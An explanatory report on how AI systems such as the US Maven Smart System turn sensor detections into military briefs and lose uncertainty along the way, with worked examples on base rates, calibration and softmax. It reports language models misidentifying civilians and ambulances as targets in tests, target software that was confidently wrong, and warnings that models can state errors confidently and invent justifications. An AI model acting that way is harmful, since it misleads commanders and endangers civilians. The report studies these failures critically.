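# AI summaries of sensor data in military intelligence: how doubt is lost and how it can be kept in view

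## From sensor readings to a written judgement: the basic ideas

Military intelligence is the work of collecting and interpreting information about an adversary and the area where forces operate, for the commanders of those forces. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), its role in the US armed forces is to provide information, assessments and estimates that support a commander's decisions. Much of this material reaches the commander in writing. A threat assessment is a judgement of what an object or actor is, what it can do and what it may intend. A situation report is a short, regular account of what is happening in an area, as far as the reporting unit knows.

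Armed forces usually describe this work as a cycle. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* gives it four steps. The first is direction, in which staff decide what they need to find out and assign sensors to it. Collection, processing and dissemination follow. NATO's *AJP-2* divides processing further, into collation, evaluation, analysis and integration, and interpretation. US joint doctrine lists six categories of work, which all run at once throughout a campaign. The practice varies less than the labels. In each case, several people help reduce a large amount of raw material to a few sentences, and they have to leave things out to do so.

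A decision-support system is software that gives a person information, assessments or recommendations but leaves the decision to that person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates the first such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees. Models trained on data now recognise vehicles in imagery, sift radio traffic, merge the results and draft briefings, and products such as the US Maven Smart System combine several of these functions in one interface. The main argument for using them is that satellites, drones and radars produce so much data that some machine processing is becoming hard to avoid. Public information about how well they work is limited. Wood and colleagues point out that militaries keep many details secret and that journalists often repeat the makers' marketing.

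### One vehicle under trees

The following example is invented. A brigade holds a river crossing, and its commander wants to know whether the enemy has mobile missile launchers within range. One morning a drone photographs a forest track eleven kilometres to the north. The image shows a long vehicle under the trees, with about half its outline visible.

Some of the important decisions came before anyone saw the picture. A collection manager, the officer who matches sensors to the commander's questions, sent a drone with an ordinary camera on this route at this hour. That choice limited the image to a slanting view through some haze and a good deal of foliage. A radar might have shown the vehicle's full length, but the radar was covering another area.

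An object-recognition model then processes the image and draws a box around the vehicle, with the label "launcher" and the number 0.87. This is a detection, an output that marks a certain kind of object as present at a certain place in an image or signal. The number is a confidence score, which need not equal the chance that the detection is right. Here too, people made the decisions earlier and elsewhere. The developers chose the training pictures and the list of labels, and somebody set the score above which the software raises an alert. If the list has no label for logging trucks, the model will label a logging truck as something else or not detect it at all.

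The next step is data fusion, which combines reports from several sensors or sources into one picture. Two other items lie close to the detection on the map: a radio intercept from the same valley the evening before, and an informant's three-day-old report of "missiles on the move". Software, or an analyst using it, has to decide whether all three reports concern the same object. Depending on the decision, the map shows either a single symbol based on three reports or three weak, unrelated items. A commander who sees the single symbol cannot easily tell that it resulted from such a decision.

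A large language model now drafts the situation report. Such a model is trained on text, and it answers questions and writes summaries by predicting likely words. For the vehicle, it writes "Launcher detected 11 km north of crossing, supported by signals and human reporting." An analyst with forty other items to clear approves it. The line omits the haze, the 0.87 and the age of the informant's report, although some evidence supports every word in it. Commercial products compress information in a similar way. Primer, a US software company, advertises a system that filters intercepted Russian speech, translates it into English and reduces it to bullet points. Wood and colleagues worry that such a system could misread harmless local expressions as suspect, and someone reading the bullet points would be unlikely to notice the mistake.

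The commander then decides whether to strike, send another drone, move the brigade or wait. This report uses "operator" for anyone who acts on the system's output. The commander and the analyst who approved the draft are both operators, as a targeting officer or a member of a weapons crew would be. Each of them needs provenance from the previous step, which is the record of which sources a statement rests on and what happened to them along the way. With that record, the commander could discover that "human reporting" refers to what one informant said three days ago.

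### Where the doubt comes from

Kent, who worked on the CIA's national estimates, began *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) with a briefing officer describing the results of a photo reconnaissance flight. The officer first reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway. Kent treats this as close to indisputable fact, because the camera reproduced almost exactly what was there. The officer then says the airfield is "almost certainly" military, which Kent treats as an inference from circumstantial evidence, about 90% likely to be right. Finally, the officer says that the country could lengthen the runway and make the field part of its system of strategic bases, and that it is possible, or even probable, that it will. Whether it will may be something no one alive can know, since its government may not have decided.

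The vehicle under the trees is harder to judge than the airfield on every count. To begin with, the data are poor. Cloud, foliage, a bad angle or age can leave an image without the details needed to tell what it shows. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired its Scud missiles from mobile launchers, and more than 80% of the launches took place at night. Strike aircraft crews saw 42 launches but could find the target well enough to attack it in only eight of those cases. These figures come from Keaney and Cohen's 1993 summary of the Gulf War Air Power Survey, reproduced on PBS Frontline's *weapons* page.

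Even when the data are good, an object can fit several descriptions. Coalition aircrews reported destroying around 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more, but Keaney and Cohen could not confirm that fixed-wing aircraft had destroyed any. The crews had mostly hit something, but most of the objects, and perhaps all, appeared to have been decoys or vehicles such as tanker trucks, whose infrared and radar signatures nobody could tell from a launcher's. No AI was involved. A sharper image of the same kind would not have helped much, because it would still have lacked a feature that distinguishes launchers from tanker trucks. Under US joint doctrine, intelligence staff should confirm earlier analysis by several methods to counter deception, which is a related problem.

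The Scud hunt also shows why it matters where a claim comes from. The US Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents* repeats the finding that most and possibly all of the 100 launchers reported struck were decoys or look-alikes. A reader who found both pages might count them as two confirmations, but they amount to one because the department cites the same survey.

Sensors also cannot detect intention. If the vehicle is a launcher, it may be about to fire, hiding or broken down, and its crew may be waiting for an order that nobody has yet decided to give. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists "What will the enemy do?" among the questions whose uncertainty no decision-support system can remove. It distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. An analyst can use physics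 to calculate how far a known missile can fly, but not to predict whether this crew will launch it tonight.

The score of 0.87 does not separate any of this. At best, it reflects how well the visible part of the vehicle matches the training pictures of launchers. A sentence such as "launcher preparing to fire" adds a claim about the crew's plans to a claim about the vehicle's shape, and the score then seems to support both.

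### A thousand vehicles, ten launchers

A confidence score is useful to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims made at 80% confidence are true. Weather forecasters can check their calibration against the next day's weather, but a military unit often cannot check its own, because it may never find out what was under the trees. People have trouble with calibration too. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book that grew out of articles for CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) describes an analyst who estimates a range for future missile production and puts the chance that the true figure lies inside it at 75%. Over many such estimates, a quarter of the true figures should fall outside the range, but in experiments far more do. Engineers can correct models' scores, but their methods depend on test data that resemble the conditions in which the model will be used.

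Places differ in their base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among everything examined, before any detection. An area might have 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers. A detector finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990.

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 49 | about 58 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 941 | about 942 |
| All | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

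So the operator receives about 58 alerts, and 9 of them are right. As a formula, the chance that a flagged vehicle is a launcher is

(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.15

or some 15%. It is quite possible to describe the same detector, truthfully, as 95% accurate, since it sorts about 950 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. Nearly all of that success consists of leaving ordinary trucks alone.

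The words "launcher detected" convey none of this. They are the same for each of the 9 correct alerts and each of the 49 false ones, and they don't mention the 990 other vehicles. They would also be the same in a launcher depot where 500 of the 1,000 vehicles are launchers. There the same detector would flag 450 launchers and 25 other vehicles, so 95% of its alerts would be right. If its makers tested it on pictures in which half the vehicles were launchers, they could report excellent results in good faith, but most of its alerts on the forest track would still be false. Even cutting the rate of false flags from 5% to 1% would raise the share of correct alerts on the original 1,000 vehicles only to about 48%.

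The detector is still useful. It reduced 1,000 vehicles to 58 and kept nine of the ten launchers, so people have far fewer pictures to look at. It works well for deciding where to look next, but it misleads when someone downstream reads an alert as a finding. The 15% figure also may not be right for the vehicle on the forest track. A long vehicle under cover in a valley with recent radio traffic is more likely to be a launcher than a random truck on a main road, so its base rate is higher than one in a hundred. Somebody has to estimate how much higher, and there is no sign in the summary that anybody did.

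People neglected base rates long before machine detection. Bar-Hillel (1977), in a study for the US defence research agency DARPA, called this one of the more potent errors of judgement that her research had found. The standard military illustration is in Heuer's chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*. A US pilot over Indochina identifies an attacking jet as Cambodian, and tests show that he identifies such aircraft correctly 80% of the time. However, 85% of the jets in the area are Vietnamese and the rest are Cambodian. In 100 such encounters he would report 29 Cambodian jets, and 12 of those reports (41%) would be right, but most people put the chance that his report is right at 80%.

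Fusion can make alerts much more reliable if the sensors' errors are independent. Suppose a second sensor with the same error rates examines the 58 flagged vehicles. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first sensor's, it will confirm about 8 of the 9 launchers and only two or three of the 49 false alarms, raising the share of correct alerts from 15% to roughly 77%. But if both sensors mistake the same tanker trucks for launchers, as radar and infrared did in Iraq, the share stays at 15%, even though the summary can now report that two sensors agree.

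### How likely, and on what evidence

Analytic confidence is how good the evidence behind a judgement is, stated separately from how likely the judgement is to be true. A model's confidence score does not measure this, despite its name. Two analysts may both put the chance that the vehicle is a launcher at 60%, one from a single hazy photograph and the other from the same photograph plus a radar image, an intercept and a patrol's report, some of it pointing towards a launcher and some away. If the photograph turns out to carry the wrong date, the first analyst has no evidence left, while the second hardly needs to change the estimate. This matters to a commander because thin evidence is a reason to look again before acting, if there is time.

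In practice the two are easy to confuse. An article published by the CIA on the intelligence community's struggle to express uncertainty says that the community has no agreed definition of analytic uncertainty, and it quotes Wikipedia on "analytic confidence". Decades earlier, Richard Helms, then director of central intelligence, responded to a critical 1971 government review by admitting that his analysts had failed to acknowledge uncertainty explicitly. He added that readers are seldom grateful when analysts do acknowledge it.

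Ordinary words for likelihood also lose information. Heuer describes an analyst who had written that a cease-fire "is holding but could be broken within a week". Asked for a number, the analyst said he had meant about 30%, but a colleague who had helped write the piece thought about 80%. Formal scales for stating likelihood are one response to this problem. Without such a convention, a language model that condenses the sentence has only the ambiguous word "could" to work from.

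Joining events into a story also distorts people's sense of how likely they are. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the vehicle is a launcher, a 70% chance that a launcher there would be armed, and a 70% chance that an armed one would fire today. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Heuer reports that people tend to average the steps and so estimate 70%. Each plausible detail makes the account more convincing but less likely to be true, which is a problem for anyone who has to turn scattered reports into a readable paragraph.

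How much of this the operator catches depends partly on how much they trust the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not report. An analyst shows it by passing on the alert unexamined, or by never searching for the tenth launcher, which the detector overlooked. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgement, as a crew might after a week of false alarms. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) treats both as dangers in military use, and notes that there is little behavioural research on automation bias among soldiers. Language models may make checking harder. CSET warns that they can present wrong information confidently, invent justifications and make people readier to accept a bad recommendation.

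The central question is when a summary leaves its reader surer than the evidence allows. Suppose the evidence about the vehicle under the trees, properly weighed, supports a 40% chance that it is a launcher, but the commander reads the situation report and believes the chance is 90%. That gap can arise without anyone lying, since the model did output "launcher", there was an intercept, and an informant did speak of missiles. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that decision-makers who are not told how strong the evidence is have to guess. Adding "possibly" to every line would not close the gap, because a commander who reads the word forty times a day will soon stop noticing it.

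## How the US Maven Smart System turns sensor data into summaries

Of the publicly described systems, the Maven Smart System most closely matches the chain that turned a half-hidden vehicle into "Launcher detected". US forces use it to gather sensor data on one map, find possible targets and choose weapons to strike them. It now also includes language models that answer questions and help officials write briefs. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest open description. It draws on Pentagon video demonstrations, unpublished documents from the main contractor and Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*. Most of that material comes from people who built, bought or sell the system, and they give much more detail about what it can do than about how often it is wrong.

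Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to fighting units. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, took over. The programme still produces image-recognition models, and the Maven Smart System is the Palantir platform where people see what those models find. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, produced the image models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered all oversight of the platform to move to that office. So for about four years, anything the NGA learned about an image model's weak spots had to pass from one organisation to another to reach the people managing the text functions.

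### From 179 feeds to a one-page brief

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources to its version of the platform by 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown considerably since. The feeds can include drone video, satellite radar, ground radar, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts used to consult these on separate systems, and sometimes collected printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March 2026 that his people had spent 97% of their time gathering the data and 3% analysing it.

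Image models search satellite pictures and drone video for objects they can recognise, and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst can then review the model's label, a step CSIS calls human validation. The same map also shows the other feeds, the positions of friendly forces and information about civilians. An operator who selects a detection gets a ranked list of the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, compares them by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result. Pentagon demonstrations show the whole sequence in one interface.

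The platform's tools also use AI to estimate civilian harm and assess damage after a strike, according to a commentary by the British think tank RUSI, available in Ukrainian from iPress as *Швидкість замість обмірковування. Оборонний ШІ за межами заголовків*. People carry the work from one tool to the next, and armed forces differ in how much of each task they automate. RUSI rejects the idea that the algorithms turn raw data into a finished, approved target by themselves.

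The language models run on top of all this, in a layer Palantir calls its Artificial Intelligence Platform. One tool lets users analyse documents they upload, another provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information, and a third lets staff build language-model functions without writing code. Sean Batir, Maven's chief technology officer at the NGA until 2025, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and can help analysts interpret what an adversary intends. In March 2026 Palantir described an arrangement in which detections from an outside AI system flow into Maven and an assistant answers questions about them in ordinary language. Such an assistant works from a list of labelled objects and may never process the picture itself.

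The evidence for the last step, the written summary, is weaker. It comes from a BBC report of October 2026, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. According to the BBC's sources, analysts and other officials used Maven to find and organise satellite imagery and drone footage, then fed the data into Claude, the language model made by the US company Anthropic, and into other models, for tasks such as identifying possible targets. One unnamed source said officials often used the technology when compiling one-page briefs for their superiors. Palantir had demonstrated the system to that source earlier in the year, and a demonstration is better evidence of what a vendor wants a product to do than of how staff officers use it.

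### Where a score or a date could go missing

CSIS documents the system's functions and the BBC's source describes the briefs, but neither traces a real detection from the yellow box to the finished brief. What gets lost along the way can therefore only be inferred from how the parts fit together.

Suppose the vehicle under the trees had entered Maven with its score of 0.87. An analyst who confirms the label converts an uncertain detection into a yes-or-no judgement. If the record then reads "launcher, validated", an assistant asked "How many launchers are within 20 kilometres of the crossing?" can answer by counting records. It might answer "three" when the three detections scored 0.62, 0.87 and 0.97. Even if those scores were perfectly calibrated and the errors independent, the chance that all three objects were launchers would be 0.62 × 0.87 × 0.97, or about 52%. The assistant could report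 the scores as well, but only if a developer designed it to.

Rejected alternatives probably disappear early in the process. Many image models score every label on their list but pass on only the highest, so "tanker truck, 0.09" may be gone before the box appears on anyone's screen. An analyst who considers and rejects that label may leave no record of it either. In the Scud hunt of 1991, aircrews needed to keep in mind that a suspected launcher might be a tanker truck.

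A summary can omit an image's age without anyone deciding to leave it out. In its documents, Palantir promises users a live, synchronised view of the battlefield. That view may well be live in the sense that everyone sees the same map at the same moment, but the objects on it can come from images taken at quite different times. A launcher that left the forest track six hours ago at 30 kilometres an hour could now be 180 kilometres away while the map still shows it at the track. The image file will normally record when the image was taken, but a brief written from the map symbol will omit that time unless the brief's format has a place for it.

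Labels can also become more definite as they pass from one stage to the next. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an Airwars explainer built around a fictional war, gives a plausible example in which algorithms flag twelve sites of unusual activity and the army designates all twelve as potential targets. The designation adds a claim about what the enemy does at those sites, when the algorithms had only compared them with last month's pictures. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, also points out that faulty sensors and mislabelled data make such systems less reliable even before they flag a site.

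These losses can be avoided. Because Maven keeps the feeds together, an analyst who doubts a box can check another sensor's view of the same spot much more easily than someone holding a printout. But the commander who receives the one-page brief may not be using Maven. If so, the risk is greatest when a statement is taken out of Maven and written into a document.

### Speed and rigour

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the war produced the highest target counts linked to Maven so far. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. By 5 March the total had passed 2,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), and the head of Central Command had described the operation as nearly double the scale of the opening assault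 on Iraq in 2003.

Use of the system grew with the war. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* describes plans to extend it to logistics, supply chains and budgets. The case for its speed rests mainly on statements like these:

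| Claim | Who made it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 targets struck in 38 days in Iran | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief (Harper) | Targets |
| A cell of about 20 people matches one of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war | An assessment of exercises in 2023–2024 (CSIS) | Staff |
| Language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image models | An unnamed NGA official, in Manson's book (CSIS) | Speed |
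| New satellite images arrive in minutes, with detections marked, where commanders used to wait hours | Stanley (Defense One) | Delay |

None of these figures measures mistakes. CSIS nevertheless concludes that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because the interface lets people assign tasks and validate the AI's labels. This shows that people can check the labels, but not how many they check, how long they spend on each or how often they reject one.

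The same article contains a better argument for the claim. On Cukor's figures, an analyst on a ten-hour shift used to have 18 minutes for analysis. Software that took over even half of the gathering would free almost five more hours, so the analyst could check each target far more carefully and still finish sooner. The older way of working was not very rigorous either, since some drone footage went entirely unwatched. Without a detector, nobody would realistically have looked at much of the material. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of the firm's images.

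The argument depends on how a unit uses the time it saves. The unit can do more checking, handle more targets or do the same work with fewer people, and the published figures suggest the last two. The exercise cell had about one hundredth of the staff of its predecessor. Its performance is also hard to interpret, because the passage that CSIS quotes gives no count of false detections. Exercise organisers are unusually well placed to make that count, since they usually know where they have put the targets. The passage instead compares the cell with one "widely viewed as the most efficient in U.S. military history", which does not show how accurate either cell was.

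Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in a CBS interview covered by the French site Clubic that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If those people worked 40-hour weeks, the old method took four hours of work per strike, and the new one takes about 14 seconds. These are a supplier's figures, and they are for planning, so other people may spend much longer deciding whether each target is valid. Sankar describes targeting as a process, not a choice left to the machine. But 14 seconds is too short for the planner to reopen an image and look at its date, so any such check has to happen elsewhere in the process.

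Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics made a similar complaint at a hearing in Washington in September 2026. They warned that AI may speed up targeting beyond people's ability to authenticate it. Neither their warning nor the Pentagon's praise is a measurement. Settling the matter would require published figures on how many labels the human reviewers rejected, how long they took, and how many of the objects struck had been misidentified. For now, the claim that working faster does not reduce rigour is unproven, but it has not been shown to be false.

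### How often the detectors are right

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024. Bloomberg reported that year that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, the unit that had done most to try out Maven, could correctly identify a tank about 84% of the time. Maven's algorithms were correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow. Developers have had more than two years to retrain the models since then, so these figures are a poor guide to the present system. CSIS says that by all accounts performance has improved dramatically since 2024, but it doesn't give an error rate.

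The detector's drop in performance in snow matters to readers of summaries because a brief that says "two tanks at the road junction" reads the same in July and in January, even though the detector's reliability can vary widely with conditions. The confidence score may not reflect the drop either, if developers calibrated it mostly on pictures of bare ground. It is also unclear whether "correctly identify" means that the algorithms found 60% of the tanks or that 60% of their tank labels were right.

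*Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for Airwars, examines the claim that AI targeting reduces harm to civilians by looking at the early years of Maven's use in Somalia. Manson's book dates the first use of Maven's algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. Shabibi finds increased civilian harm in Somalia and no evidence that the technology reduced it. This weakens confident claims of improvement, but it doesn't show that the algorithms caused the increase. The number of strikes or the rules for approving them could also have changed, and the US military keeps secret which strikes the algorithms supported.

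In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most surveillance was on the compound, Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A passenger named Barakat lost an arm, and his two friends died. He told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only when Manson's book came out.

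This detection would count as a success in an accuracy test, because there was a vehicle and human observers had overlooked it. If Barakat's account is true, the error was in judging the vehicle to be a threat, which no image score measures. A better detector finds more vehicles of every kind, and somebody then has to work out who is inside each one.

The language models add their own errors. Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI systems, tested models from eight companies on hypothetical military cases. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that the models regularly mistook civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers for military targets. Many also mistook a school in Minab, Iran, for a military target when shown satellite images of it. A US strike had hit the school on the first day of the war. Anthropic's models did worst,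 and OpenAI's were among the best but still made such mistakes.

Vals did not test Maven, whose detectors are separate models. CSIS notes that developers often train such models on specialised data for a particular task. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that Vals had measured image recognition, not the model's competence in any real operation. The objection has some force, but image recognition was part of the job if the BBC's sources are right that officials fed imagery data into Claude and other language models to identify targets. The tests also cannot show how often a trained analyst working with such a model on military imagery would make errors.

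### Reports that no human hands touched

In Maven, as CSIS describes it, human analysts are still responsible for reviewing what the models find. The NGA has gone further. In 2025 its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency had begun circulating intelligence products made without human involvement. The machine fills in a standard template that identifies the product as machine-generated.

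The label is a safeguard because a reader who knows that no analyst has looked at a report can ask for one to do so. But it records only who made the report, not how likely the report is to be right. A count of airliners parked at a known airport on a clear day would carry the same label as a report of tanks in a snowy wood. A reader who discounted both equally would trust the first too little or the second too much. The template would need a second entry giving the detector's past accuracy on that kind of object in those conditions.

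When an officer copies a sentence from a machine-made report into a brief, the label at the top of the report is lost. If the brief then goes into a database that an AI assistant searches, the assistant can find both the original detection and the sentence derived from it, and present them as two reports that agree. This counts one detection twice, just as a reader might count one survey of the Scud hunt twice after seeing it cited on two pages. No public evidence shows that an assistant has done this with the NGA's products.

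### From Claude to its replacements

Claude was the first model from a leading AI company to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and until 2026 it supplied Maven's language functions. Palantir had announced its partnership with Anthropic, which makes Claude, in November 2024. Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the contract because the Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk and then, on 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, gave his department six months to stop using its products.

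Central Command kept using Claude in that war. NDTV's *How Anthropic's Claude AI Helped US Bomb Iran*, an opinion piece, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the command used it for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles, and notes that nobody has disclosed what those terms meant in practice. The Cove, an Australian Army website, says that Claude's specific role in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro remains classified. It infers from the system's architecture that Claude combined intelligence from several sources, which is a reasonable guess.

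Accounts conflict on when Claude left Maven. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) quotes Stanley in March as saying that even starting the change would take more than a month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said all of the Maven work had moved "months ago". But several people told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in the last days of September or the first days of October, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. Michael spoke on the record but had a reason to make the transition look smooth. The BBC had more sources, several of them anonymous. Both accounts could be partly right if some units switched long before others.

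The end point is better established. On 5 October 2026 the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* quotes a spokesperson in almost the same words, so the two stories count as one official confirmation. Ten days earlier, a federal appeals court in Washington had upheld the supply-chain designation by two votes to one, though in August a California judge had sided with Anthropic in a related case.

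Sankar says the replacements are models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can run on their own machines. Vincent reports that Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much more than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Michael thinks the Pentagon was wrong to rely on any single model. Having several protects it if one supplier withdraws or falls behind.

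Changing the model can change how the summaries express doubt. Given the same detections and instructions, one model may write "possible launcher" where another writes "launcher". A commander who had spent a year learning how much weight to give the system's wording would have to relearn this, possibly without knowing that anything had changed. Users' preference and speed, the two qualities Michael mentioned, are poor guides here, because a brief without qualifications is quicker to read and many people will prefer it.

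### NATO and China

NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025 for its military headquarters in Europe and declared it fully operational in June 2026, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. Germany and France have not adopted it for their national forces, and the head of Germany's cyber command has ruled out buying it because he finds the idea of a private company's staff having access to a national military database unthinkable. Much less is public about China. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's openly available language model, into a tool called ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence. The researchers did not say whether any unit had put it into service.

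## The US Air Force test in which an image model was confidently wrong

None of the public accounts of Maven compares the system's confidence scores with its accuracy, but an Air Force general gave both figures for another American program in 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence and surveillance officer on the Air Force staff, on a test of experimental target-recognition software. The software first worked with one sensor's oblique views of a single surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor, which was used to search for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the software was right perhaps 25% of the time but was confident that it was right 90% of the time.

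He blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and did not want the Air Force to give up on AI for finding targets. His explanation is plausible, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles had all changed at once, and he did not separate their effects.

The Air Force appears never to have published the test. Defense One reports that the software had performed well before the change, but it does not name the program or the model, or give the number of images or the earlier accuracy. It is also unclear whether 90% was the average confidence score or a looser estimate. Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding*, from that December, repeats Defense One's account, so the whole account depends on one officer's spoken remarks. In experiments that others can check, researchers have since found that accuracy can fall without confidence falling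 with it.

### What a change of angle does to accuracy

The closest match on accuracy comes from a study of radar images. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained image models on radar pictures of 40 types of civilian vehicle and tested them on pictures from angles missing from the training set. A model trained at one angle was right 83–89% of the time on new pictures from that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. The models still did better than guessing, which would have scored 2.5%, but these drops make it plausible that a change from an oblique view to a near-vertical one could reduce accuracy as much as Simpson described.

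Shaya also blacked out the vehicles. A model trained and tested on the surroundings alone still named the right type 63% of the time, presumably because pictures of the same vehicle tended to share a patch of ground. Such background cues stop helping when the ground changes. When Shaya tested models on scenes not in the training set, accuracy fell from 97% to 23%, and removing the background raised it to 31%. A change of season could have a similar effect if a detector relies on grass or bare soil, which may be part of the reason Maven's algorithms did so badly in snow.

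Another of Shaya's experiments more closely resembles the situation of an army that has many pictures of common vehicles but few of the enemy's rarest ones. The training set included pictures of 30 vehicle types from the test angle, but showed the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. The model recognised those ten 9% of the time, compared with 22% when no type had pictures from the test angle. It mislabelled 89.5% of the pictures of those ten as one of the 30 familiar types. Shaya calls such errors confident but did not measure the model's confidence, and the work is a single-author preprint.

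More pictures would help, but Defense One notes that images of Russian or Chinese missiles from every side are hard to get, and that researchers increasingly make artificial ones. However, *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), which presents a faster radar simulator, warns that recognisers trained on simulated images generalise poorly to real measurements when the two differ too much.

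### How internal scores become percentages

An image classifier first computes a raw score for every label on its list. These scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns them into percentages:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + ... + exp(z_K)]

Here z_k is the raw score for label k, K is the number of labels, and exp is the exponential function, which makes every score positive and stretches the differences between them. Suppose the model gives the half-hidden vehicle scores of 5.0 for "launcher", 2.7 for "tanker truck" and 1.9 for "logging truck". The exponentials are about 148.4, 14.9 and 6.7, and dividing each by their sum gives 87%, 9% and 4%.

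The percentages across the developer's list always add up to 100, so nothing is left for an object that is not on it. They also depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Raw scores of −5.0, −7.3 and −8.1 would give the same 87%, although the vehicle now matches every label badly. An unfamiliar object can therefore receive a high percentage only because "launcher" fits it least badly. Some detectors score each label separately, so all their scores can be low at once, but their training rewards high scores for correct labels in much the same way.

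During training, the usual penalty for each picture is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct label. At 90% the penalty is about 0.105, and at 99% it is about 0.010. In theory, if 70% of a very large set of similar-looking vehicles are launchers, a model gets the lowest average penalty by giving each one a 70% chance of being a launcher. But a large network can learn to label nearly all its training pictures correctly. It can then reduce the penalty further by widening the gaps between its raw scores for the different labels, which pushes its percentages towards 100 whether or not it does equally well on new pictures.

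Training also doesn't adjust the network to give lower scores to views missing from the training set. An overhead picture of a missile activates some mixture of the features learned from oblique pictures, and the gap between the top two scores may be as wide as for an oblique picture. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found a possible sign of this inside models pretrained on satellite or aerial images. When the researchers degraded a picture, these models' internal representation of it changed less than in models pretrained on ordinary photographs. The satellite and aerial models lost as much useful information, but their confidence barely fell as the representation changed. This is a correlation across a small group of models, and one of the models whose representation changed less was also the least overconfident.

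### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually summarise the mismatch between confidence and accuracy as expected calibration error. They sort a model's predictions into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands that hold more predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

N is the number of predictions, n_b the number in band b, acc(b) the share of those that are right and conf(b) their average confidence. With 100 invented detections, it works like this:

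| Confidence band | Detections | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 10 (50%) | 0.10 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 18 (60%) | 0.20 |
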